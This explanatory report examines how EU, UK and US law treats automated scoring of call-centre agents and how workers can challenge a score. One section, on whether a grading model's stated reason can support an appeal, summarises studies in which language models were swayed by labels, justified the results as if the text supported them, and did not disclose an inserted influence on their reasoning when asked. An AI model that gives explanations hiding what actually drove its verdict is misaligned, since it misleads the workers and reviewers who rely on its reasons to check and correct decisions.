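Some laws restrict only decisions that software makes alone, or give workers extra rights only in that case. Under those laws, it matters a great deal whether a manager really took part in the decision, because an employer can say that a person made it even if the manager signs off every failing score without reading it. Other laws cover any decision that software has influenced, so a manager's signature makes little difference to whether they apply.

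### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

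None of the exceptions suits an employer that wants to automate disciplinary decisions. Workers can seldom consent freely, few laws authorise such decisions, and it is hard to claim that software is necessary for a task supervisors used to do without it. The employer will therefore usually argue that a manager made the decision, or that its effect was minor.

The ban would have little effect if any human involvement exempted a decision from it. European regulators said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results without influencing them. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. For a disputed call, that would surely include the recording.

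### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. A woman who was refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose how much weight it gave each factor. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank chose whom to lend to.

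The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

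Call scoring fits this ruling only in part, because an employer usually controls both the scoring and the discipline, with the vendor working on its instructions. A worker therefore knows whom to ask. But the court focused on what a score does in practice, and that reasoning readily applies to call scoring. An employer that calls its scores advisory will have trouble defending that description if a low score nearly always leads to a warning.

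How often managers follow the software can't show whether they reviewed its results. Suppose 100 agents miss their monthly target and managers give 97 of them a warning. The managers may have signed whatever the dashboard showed them, or they may have listened to the calls and agreed with the software 97 times. Someone has to check what the managers did to find out which happened.

### Uber and Ola

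The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this in April 2023, in cases that drivers in Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It said specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this.

The appeal court found the evidence insufficient because Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, or shown that anyone had talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The judges concluded that human involvement had been little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. In practice, an employer needs evidence of what its reviewers do, and showing that a review team exists is not enough.

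Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid. The Amsterdam courts treated this as an automated decision too. The ruling is useful for call centres because it concerned deductions from pay, which are much less serious than losing a job.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Complaints from 171 French drivers had started the investigation.

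The fine was about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, out of a maximum of 4 percent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber says it has appealed, and the fine may well be reduced or overturned, since close to 40 percent of the total value of GDPR fines announced so far has been annulled or is under challenge.

Uber deactivated drivers because customers kept rating them badly, which is uncomfortably close to ranking call centre agents by their customers' sentiment. But the case was legally easy. *Automated decisions* (2026), from France's regulator, the CNIL, explains that the deactivations counted as automated because no human intervened at all. If Uber had given someone two minutes to look at each driver, the authority would have had to decide whether that was enough. Its draft guidance from 2025 suggests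 how it might do so. PPC Land reports that, under the draft, reviewers need genuine power to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it.

### A manager with a failing score

The table applies these rulings to four ways of using a call score. Its answers are only probable, because the leading cases concern loans and taxi drivers.

| What happens after a low score | The human part | Does Article 22 apply? |
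|---|---|---|
| A trainer discusses the call with the agent | The trainer decides what to raise | Probably not, because the effect is small |
| Payroll software withholds a £100 monthly bonus | None | Yes, if £100 a month is significant to the agent |
| A manager signs a formal warning from the dashboard | A signature | Probably, on the reasoning in the Uber appeal |
| A manager plays the recording, hears the agent's side and can drop the case | A real review | Probably not |

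The bonus is easy to overlook as an automated decision because people rarely think of payroll as decision-making. A manager designed the formula, but no manager considers the agent's case before the agent loses the money.

Employers are most likely to go wrong with the signed warning. To defend it, an employer would need records of which recordings the manager played, how long each review took, what instructions the manager had, and how often a review changed the score. A log showing 40 warnings signed in an hour would count heavily against the employer. A respectable override rate would help to show that the manager had authority, but not that the manager used it well.

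A warning based on a monthly average is harder to check. If an agent takes 800 calls a month, a manager who listens carefully to her five worst has heard only 0.6 percent of the evidence, all of it selected by the software. In the Uber ruling, the court didn't say how much evidence a person must check when there is too much to review in full. A sensible answer might be a blind audit of a random sample of that agent's calls, which would give the manager some independent evidence for or against the software's average.

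### Proposals to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the proposal would reframe Article 22 from an individual right to a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new article would also state that an organisation may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision.

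That last point matters most for the contract exception. Under the present text, an employer has to explain why it needed software when a supervisor could have done the job. The new text would greatly weaken the objection that a supervisor could have done it. It might not help an employer that has no valid exception, and the PPC Land report says only that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different.

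None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the data protection changes in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### The AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal. A model that grades employees' calls fits that description even if a manager makes the final decision.

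The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment from its high-risk class, but the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. Co-op Legal Services' defence that its tool only supports staff would therefore not take such a tool out of the high-risk class in the EU.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between supplier and employer. The supplier has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

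- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's operation and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system, and tell workers when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

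*Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's research briefing for the European Parliament, points out that the AI Act puts fewer duties on users of high-risk systems, who would include employers, than on suppliers. That division makes sense for software features, such as a link to the right moment in a recording. It makes less sense for oversight, because the employer decides how many cases a manager has to review in a given time.

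The requirement to "remain aware" is also modest. In the European Commission's own experiment, HR and banking professionals picked up some of the AI's bias even though they had been warned. An employer could train its managers, document the training and give them an override button without knowing how many wrong scores they catch, and the Act does not expressly require it to find out.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in late July moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The amendment also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a sufficient level. The stricter rule on the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

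Systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer that buys scoring software next year might therefore use it for years without these duties. That depends largely on what counts as a substantial modification. There is a good case for counting a new language model inside the product, because it can shift agents' scores so much, but suppliers will have a reason to disagree, since it would bring their products under the rules.

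The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from their voices already applies. Until the end of 2027, an EU employer's duties on human review come mainly from the GDPR.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's most detailed rules on human review protect people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers automated systems that take *or support* decisions about these workers, so a platform can't avoid most of its duties by adding a human reviewer.

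It also requires that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful. The people who oversee the software need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. That protection is unusual and sensible, because a team leader who expects trouble for being lenient will confirm doubtful scores even if she has the formal power to override them.

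At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how these systems' decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. This is closer than anything in Article 22 to a requirement to check whether the arrangement works. But two years is a long interval for software whose supplier may change the model every few months.

A worker who gets a bad decision can ask for a review. The platform must answer in writing, with precise reasons, within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is not possible. Because the two periods start at different times, the deadline for correction can pass before the answer is due. If a platform blocks a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, its answer is due by 24 March, but any correction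 was due by 15 March.

Errors are common enough for this to matter. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Many workers therefore lost access to their income by mistake, though the error rate across all deactivations may be different, because the result depends on whom the survey reached and who contested the decision.

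Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, still had no published draft the day before the deadline.

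On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can also take them to the Court of Justice, which last year fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Unions warn that some countries plan to use the implementation of the new directive to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026).

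An agent who takes calls for a company through a freelance platform could benefit from these rules, but an employee of that company could not, even if the same software grades both on the same kind of calls.

### Extending the rules to employees

The European Parliament wants to end that difference. In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, it asks the Commission to propose a law for all workers in the EU and sets out what the law should contain. It notes that a computer program monitors the performance of 26.5 percent of those workers.

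Under Parliament's resolution, human oversight "must not be merely a formalistic exercise", and whoever does it needs a real ability to understand the system and intervene, allowing for automation bias. Parliament would require a human to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and disciplinary action, and those decisions would also be subject to human review. Workers could ask for an explanation of any decision that software had substantially influenced, including performance evaluations, and for a review if they thought the decision infringed their rights.

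The list of decisions that a human must make does not include performance evaluation. Software could still grade every call without human review, and a person would have to decide only when the grades led to a warning or a smaller bonus. This limit is workable, since nobody could review every grade. But a person who bases a pay cut on a wrong average will also make the wrong decision, unless the duty to oversee the system includes checking the grades.

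Parliament would also prohibit employers from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological states. The platform directive already has such a ban, and neither ban is limited to voices or other biometric data. The AI Act permits sentiment scores drawn from an agent's words, but Parliament's proposal might make them illegal.

The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but the Commission is preparing one, the Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management as one of its five subjects. The second round of consultation with unions and employers ran until 28 September 2026, and the Commission promised a proposal before the end of the year (*Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). There was still no proposal on 30 November, although the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to have it adopted in early December (Aloisi and De Stefano, *Algorithmic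 Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, 2026). Governments and Parliament would then have to agree on it, and if it is a directive, member states would get time to implement it. Judging by the platform directive, it will probably be several years before the act has any effect for employees.

Pape reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wants the act to regulate algorithmic management on the principle that a human stays in control. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, says that job quality in Europe is generally good and warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine negotiation between unions and employers. Its concern about overlapping rules is reasonable, because a company that scores calls already has to consider the GDPR, the AI Act and national labour law, and another definition of human oversight could add paperwork without improving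 the reviews.

The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano reply that existing laws leave gaps, and not only because the AI Act doesn't cover tools without AI. The GDPR protects personal data, but a system can comply with it and still set targets that nobody could reasonably meet. They want workers to have an enforceable right to independent human review, and employers to stay responsible when a vendor's software is at fault. Requiring independence would be a substantial addition, because a competent, well-trained and fully authorised line manager may still be an unsuitable reviewer if their own results depend on the team's scores.

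They also want unions to bargain over these systems, because workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the gains in productivity. Three firms is a small sample, but the result is some evidence that employers can consult workers without giving up those gains.

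### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an employer must consider how much the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

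The rules for automated decisions changed more than the definition of one. An employer may now let software make significant decisions alone, provided that it has a lawful basis and the decision does not rely on specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The employer must tell the worker about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A firm like Co-op Legal Services could in principle let its software issue a warning, as long as the adviser could then get a person to review it. Employment law would still apply, and a tribunal might look unfavourably on a dismissal that no person had considered.

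The EU's rule requires a person to be involved before the decision is made, while the British rule allows human review afterwards, if the worker asks for it. A manager who reviews a complaint has the worker's explanation and a specific error to look for, which is more than most reviewers of flagged calls have. But many workers will never ask, because they haven't noticed the mistake or don't want to be known as difficult.

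The British wording also gives employers a reason to exaggerate their managers' role, because the safeguards do not apply if the managers' involvement is meaningful. A worker whose case a manager looked at for thirty seconds may therefore have fewer rights on paper than one whose case no manager looked at. To claim the safeguards, that worker would first have to prove that the manager's involvement was not meaningful.

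### California and other American states

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, so for now the states make the rules. The proposed SECURE Data Act would require disclosure and an opt-out for profiling used in employment decisions, according to PPC Land.

California's privacy agency has written one of the clearest definitions of human involvement anywhere. Its regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

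1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output *and* any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A manager who looks only at the dashboard fails the second test, at least when a relevant recording exists. The rules cover hiring, pay, bonuses, work allocation, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. They do not cover ordinary coaching. They also seem not to cover a written warning that has no immediate effect on pay, even though three warnings may lead to dismissal.

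From January 2027, larger businesses that use such technology for these decisions must notify workers beforehand, give them information about its use on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets workers appeal to a qualified person who has the authority to overturn the decision. None of these requirements apply to an employer whose managers meet all three conditions.

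The next table applies five sets of rules to one case, in which a manager sees an agent's failing monthly average and dismisses the agent without opening any recordings.

| Rules | Is this a human decision? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK act of 2025 | Probably not | Lawful under data protection law, with safeguards |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | No | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal |
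| AI Act, from December 2027 | Makes no difference | Competent oversight and notice to workers |
| Platform Work Directive | In form, yes | Written reasons, and a review within two weeks of a request |

California's legislature tried to go further for workers in 2025 by passing SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have forbidden employers to rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relied on it *primarily* would have needed a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file or the views of supervisors and colleagues. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He objected that its notice requirements were too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools, and he pointed to the privacy agency's rules as a partial answer.

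Under anti-discrimination law, employers have less room to argue that a human made the decision. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover systems that make employment decisions and systems that help people make them. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, discipline, dismissal and other terms of work, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. If a model gives agents lower scores because of how they speak and a manager approves those scores, the manager's approval is not a defence under either law. The worker still has to show that the scores discriminate, which is difficult without access to other workers' scores.

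In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in such decisions and provided for an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. Businesses complained about the cost, and the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops much of the original's risk management and focuses on telling people when automated technology has materially influenced a decision, and on giving those who lose out a chance to correct their data and have a person reconsider the result.

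## How a worker can challenge a score

Suppose an agent at a broadband company in the EU sells a customer an upgrade. She checks the customer's name and postcode and explains that the price does not include tax. The speech recogniser garbles the postcode and drops the "not". The company's rubric has two critical questions, one on the identity check and one on the price, and a call that fails either one scores 0. The language model marks both as failed. With a correct transcript, the call would have scored 96.

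Her average over 200 calls that month is 87.6, and the company pays a €100 bonus to agents who reach 88. Correcting this one call would raise her average by 96 / 200 = 0.48 points to 88.08, which would qualify her for the bonus.

To get the bonus, the worker has to find out about the score, obtain the evidence, understand the reason for the score, reach someone who can change it, and make sure her pay is corrected. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of justified appeals will succeed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

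### Where appeals break down

An agent who sees only her monthly average will not notice a single zero. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) cites an EU opinion survey in which 62 percent of workers knew that their employer used digital technology to manage them. Only 18 percent said the employer had explained this in detail, and 6 percent had seen the results of the automated analysis. The survey covered all kinds of management software, but call scores are the kind of result that most of them had not seen.

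She also needs the recording, because the transcript contains the errors that caused the failing score. If the company deletes recordings after 45 days and she learns of the score on day 40, she has five days to get a copy. Without the rubric, she won't know that she can fail the whole call on one question about tax.

The feedback may not help her much either. Some customer service agents in India told Partnership on AI that their software gave negative feedback without useful suggestions. She cannot tell from a line that reads "Compliance: 0" which sentence to listen for.

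A worker's chances of reaching a reviewer depend on where she works. Pannini and Benassi report that agents in some British call centres can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others reviews are hard to get. A manager who reviews a call may be able to add a comment but not change the score.

Even a successful appeal can come too late. If payroll uses the monthly average score to set bonuses on the 31st and the manager corrects the call's score on the 3rd, the worker still loses her bonus unless someone recalculates it. The employer should also remove any coaching note that came from the mistake, or the note may influence the grading of her later calls.

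### Getting the recording and the score

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a worker to a copy of the personal data her employer holds about her. The first copy is free, and the employer normally has a month to supply it. The right should cover the recording of her voice, the transcript and the scores. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that people can obtain even a profile that a company has generated about them.

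The customer's voice is also on the recording, and the employer has to protect the customer's privacy. It can mute the customer's channel or remove names, but it may not use the customer's privacy as a reason to withhold everything.

She should ask the employer in the same message to preserve the recording. Article 18 lets people require an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim, even if the organisation would otherwise delete it. Without that request, the employer could delete the recording before the month is up.

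Article 16 of the GDPR lets a worker have inaccurate data corrected. This right is more useful for correcting a wrong postcode than for challenging a low empathy score, because the employer can reply that the score accurately records an opinion.

At present, it makes no difference that the worker wants the recording for a pay dispute. The German employers' confederation, BDA (2026), acknowledges that the CJEU does not treat the purpose of a request as decisive. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR could change this. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they would let organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if someone is abusing GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. According to an official opinion on the proposal, abuse should depend on an abusive intention.

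BDA wants employees to justify their access requests and show how these help protect their data. It says staff often make requests for other reasons. Employers have a point, since answering a broad request can take days and the employee may mainly want leverage in a dispute. But an agent who asks for one recording to check one score is testing whether her data are accurate, which is a central purpose of the right of access, even if she also wants her bonus.

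Trade unions see the proposal very differently. A European Trade Union Institute study found that it would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026, netzpolitik.org). Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Like the rest of the package, these changes are not yet law.

### What an explanation must contain

The case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good, which did little to explain the refusal.

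An expert for the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead required a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Providing a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, and a company must explain its system even if it is complex. The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

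A good explanation for the agent might be: "The transcript contained no valid postcode and no statement that the price excludes tax. With both, the call would have scored 96." She would know at once what to listen for. A printout of the model's prompt and 50 confidence scores would probably not satisfy the court.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The loss of her bonus may count as one, if €100 is significant to her. If a manager had genuinely considered the case and refused the bonus, the worker could still get her data, but her right to an explanation would be much weaker.

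If the vendor objects that its prompts are trade secrets, the employer must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the worker may see. The CJEU also ruled against an Austrian law that normally denied access when disclosure would reveal a business secret. An employer has a weaker case for hiding the rubric than the vendor has for hiding its code, because workers need to know the rules to follow them.

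Few people would go to court over €100. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the woman was entitled to a better explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision is not fully automated. The worker can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the worker considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal would normally qualify and a lost bonus might, but a single failed call probably wouldn't.

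The right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it is therefore relevant only when the GDPR gives the person no explanation. It should be most useful to workers whose manager made the final decision using a dashboard.

It is less clear when the right begins. The postponement to December 2027 covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and the right depends on that classification. An employer can therefore argue that it owes no explanation until December 2027, so workers cannot be sure of the right before then.

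The Act's exemption for unmodified systems already on the market by that date may let some employers avoid it for longer. The amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, bases the exemption on when the supplier first put that type and model of system on the market. An employer could therefore buy unchanged scoring software in 2029 and still benefit from the exemption.

### Whether the model's reason can support an appeal

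The grading model usually gives a reason for its verdict. If the reason is that the agent never said the price excluded tax, she can disprove it by playing the part of the recording where she says so. She can do this without knowing whether that reason actually produced the verdict. But if something else did, such as an old coaching note, she may disprove the stated reason and get the same verdict with a new one.

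*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied this problem with a collection of 1,000 summaries. Language models compared pairs of summaries, one written by an older kind of program and one by a language model. The models saw the same texts with no labels, with correct or swapped labels, or with badges that looked credible but meant nothing. Labels and badges substantially influenced the models' judgements, and the models justified the results as if the text supported them.

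The researchers greatly reduced the effect by having the model write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before scoring. The model could not edit these notes, and it scored the summaries from them alone. An employer could grade calls the same way, which would also give the worker a fixed set of quotations to check.

Asking the model afterwards to explain its score is less promising. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's reasoning that led it to leave an expected item off a list, then asked it why the item was missing. They classified each reply by whether it disclosed the inserted reason, made up another or avoided the question. As the title indicates, the models did not disclose the influence.

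A model's written reasoning can be useful without mentioning every influence on its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it omits a hint that affected the answer. Similarly, a manager can give her real reason for a warning without listing everything that shaped her view. Tests of whether reasoning mentions an influence are also unreliable. When one model in that study judged that a hint had been mentioned, it was right only 36 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a better judge.

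An employer might use a second model to check whether the first one's reason is adequate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) gives some grounds for caution. In its study of only 30 documents, language models often disagreed about the same court document, while a legal expert's judgements were stable.

Even a true reason can be useless to the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them, but the model mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and applied again, they would have been refused again because of the house.

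An explanation gives people a way to change the result only if:

the facts it cites include at least one changeable fact from *every* independent reason for the refusal

When a refusal had several reasons, 37 percent of the explanations that fully stated a true reason failed this test. The most advanced models passed it 92 to 99 percent of the time, but even strong models often did worse when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every reason improved the results.

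The agent has the same problem as the family. If the model's explanation covers only the postcode, she can successfully challenge that point and the call will still score 0 because of the tax. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules themselves. This is easy for call scores, because ordinary software can try different answers to the failed questions and list the changes that would turn a fail into a pass.

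### Reruns and missing models

The agent might ask the company to grade the call again. A second run may give a different verdict on the same transcript, presumably more often when the case is borderline. Suppose a model fails an agent on a borderline question 60 percent of the time. If she can rerun it five times and keep the best result, she has a 92 percent chance of at least one pass. A manager who wants a fail has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one in five runs.

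The company should therefore decide in advance how many times to run the model, and report every result. Mixed results are a good reason to have a person decide. In this agent's case, a fail on every run would prove nothing, because every run uses the same faulty transcript.

By the time she appeals, the supplier may have replaced the model. The new model's verdict would show how the new model grades the call, but not why the old one failed it. To let a reviewer reconstruct a score, the employer should keep these records until the time for appeals has passed:

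- the original recording, with the speakers on separate channels;
- the exact transcript the model received, and the recogniser's name and version;
- the rubric as it stood that day, with its sub-criteria, points and automatic fails;
- the full prompt, including any past scores or coaching notes;
- the model's exact version and settings;
- its complete output for every run, and the rule for combining the runs;
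- any change a person made, with the date, the reason and what they listened to;
- every average, ranking and payment that used the score.

A rerun using these records may give a different answer, since many models generate text partly at random. But a reviewer can find both mistakes without running any model, by comparing the agent's transcript with her recording.

### What happens to appeals

Employers rarely publish how often workers appeal against automated scores or how often they win. A success rate alone wouldn't show how many wrong scores go uncorrected. Suppose 400 of 10,000 scores are wrong, and workers appeal against 40 of those and win 30 times. The company could report that three-quarters of appeals succeed, but 370 wrong scores would remain.

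Fear of retaliation probably stops some agents from appealing, though it is hard to say how many. The person who reviews the appeal may also decide on the agent's shifts or promotion. The risk is greater for someone on a short contract, because the employer can choose not to renew it. Dencik and colleagues mention short contracts at Teleperformance in Greece, where all but one of the workers they interviewed were migrants. The GDPR does not specifically protect workers from retaliation for making an access request, although national employment law may. ETUC wants the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to protect workers who report abuses.

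An employer can make it safer for an agent to appeal by sending appeals to a reviewer outside her team and keeping them out of her performance record. It should also tell team leaders how many scores reviewers have overturned, but not which agents appealed.

The burden of proof depends on the type of dispute. Inside the company, the agent usually has to show that the score is wrong. Under the GDPR, the employer must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully and keeps it accurate. An employer that refuses an access request as excessive must also prove that the request is excessive. BDA wants to remove that burden.

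In an unfair dismissal claim, a British employment tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably on what it knew after a reasonable investigation. A dismissal based on a wrong score can therefore be legally fair, but an employer that never listened to the recording would struggle to defend its investigation.

In an EU discrimination case, a worker who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. The CJEU applied this idea in 1989 in *Danfoss*, a Danish case about a pay system so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. The court held that if women showed they earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could help agents who can't see how software sets their bonuses, but they would first need figures for the whole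 group.

### Acting together

If the speech recogniser makes the same mistake on one call per month for each of 300 agents, correcting the scores individually takes 300 appeals a month, or 150 hours of work at half an hour each, and the mistake will still recur. Workers' representatives can instead negotiate a rule that a person must listen to a call before it can be failed.

| Means of challenge | What it can change | Main weakness |
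|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | One score and the pay that depends on it | The worker must notice the error and obtain the evidence |
| German works council | The scoring system and its uses, before it starts | Many workplaces have no council |
| Union agreement | Whether and how scores count in discipline | The union needs enough bargaining power |
| Grievance arbitration | A warning or dismissal, sometimes with back pay | It comes after the harm and can be slow |

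German law also lets individual employees ask their employer to discuss an appraisal, and they can bring a member of the works council to the meeting. They may also complain through the council, and the law forbids the employer to penalise them for it. The employee then has the support of someone who knows the system, and the employer can't easily treat her as a lone troublemaker.

Published contract language on AI scoring is scarce. Sean O'Brady described agreements that restrict the use of performance data for discipline, but they provide no way to correct a wrong score that lowers a bonus. A fuller agreement would also give agents access to the rubric and the recordings, set a deadline for reviews, and require back pay after a correction and notice before the supplier changes the model.

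Employees would probably welcome such negotiations. In the EU survey that ETUC cites, 77 percent wanted workers' representatives involved in the design and use of workplace technology.

In unionised American workplaces, an agent who receives a warning or loses her job can have her union file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. If the two sides can't settle it, an independent arbitrator decides. The employer normally has to prove that it had good reason for the discipline, but in a dispute over whether it calculated a bonus correctly, the union has to prove its case.

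Unlike a lone agent, the union also generally has a right under American labour law to information from the employer that is relevant to a grievance. This can include how the employer treated other workers. The union could use this information to find out whether colleagues with similar scores got warnings, or whether agents with a particular accent fail the price question unusually often, though it may have to accept data without names. If the employer has deleted the recording behind a warning, the arbitrator may well decide that the employer can't prove its case.
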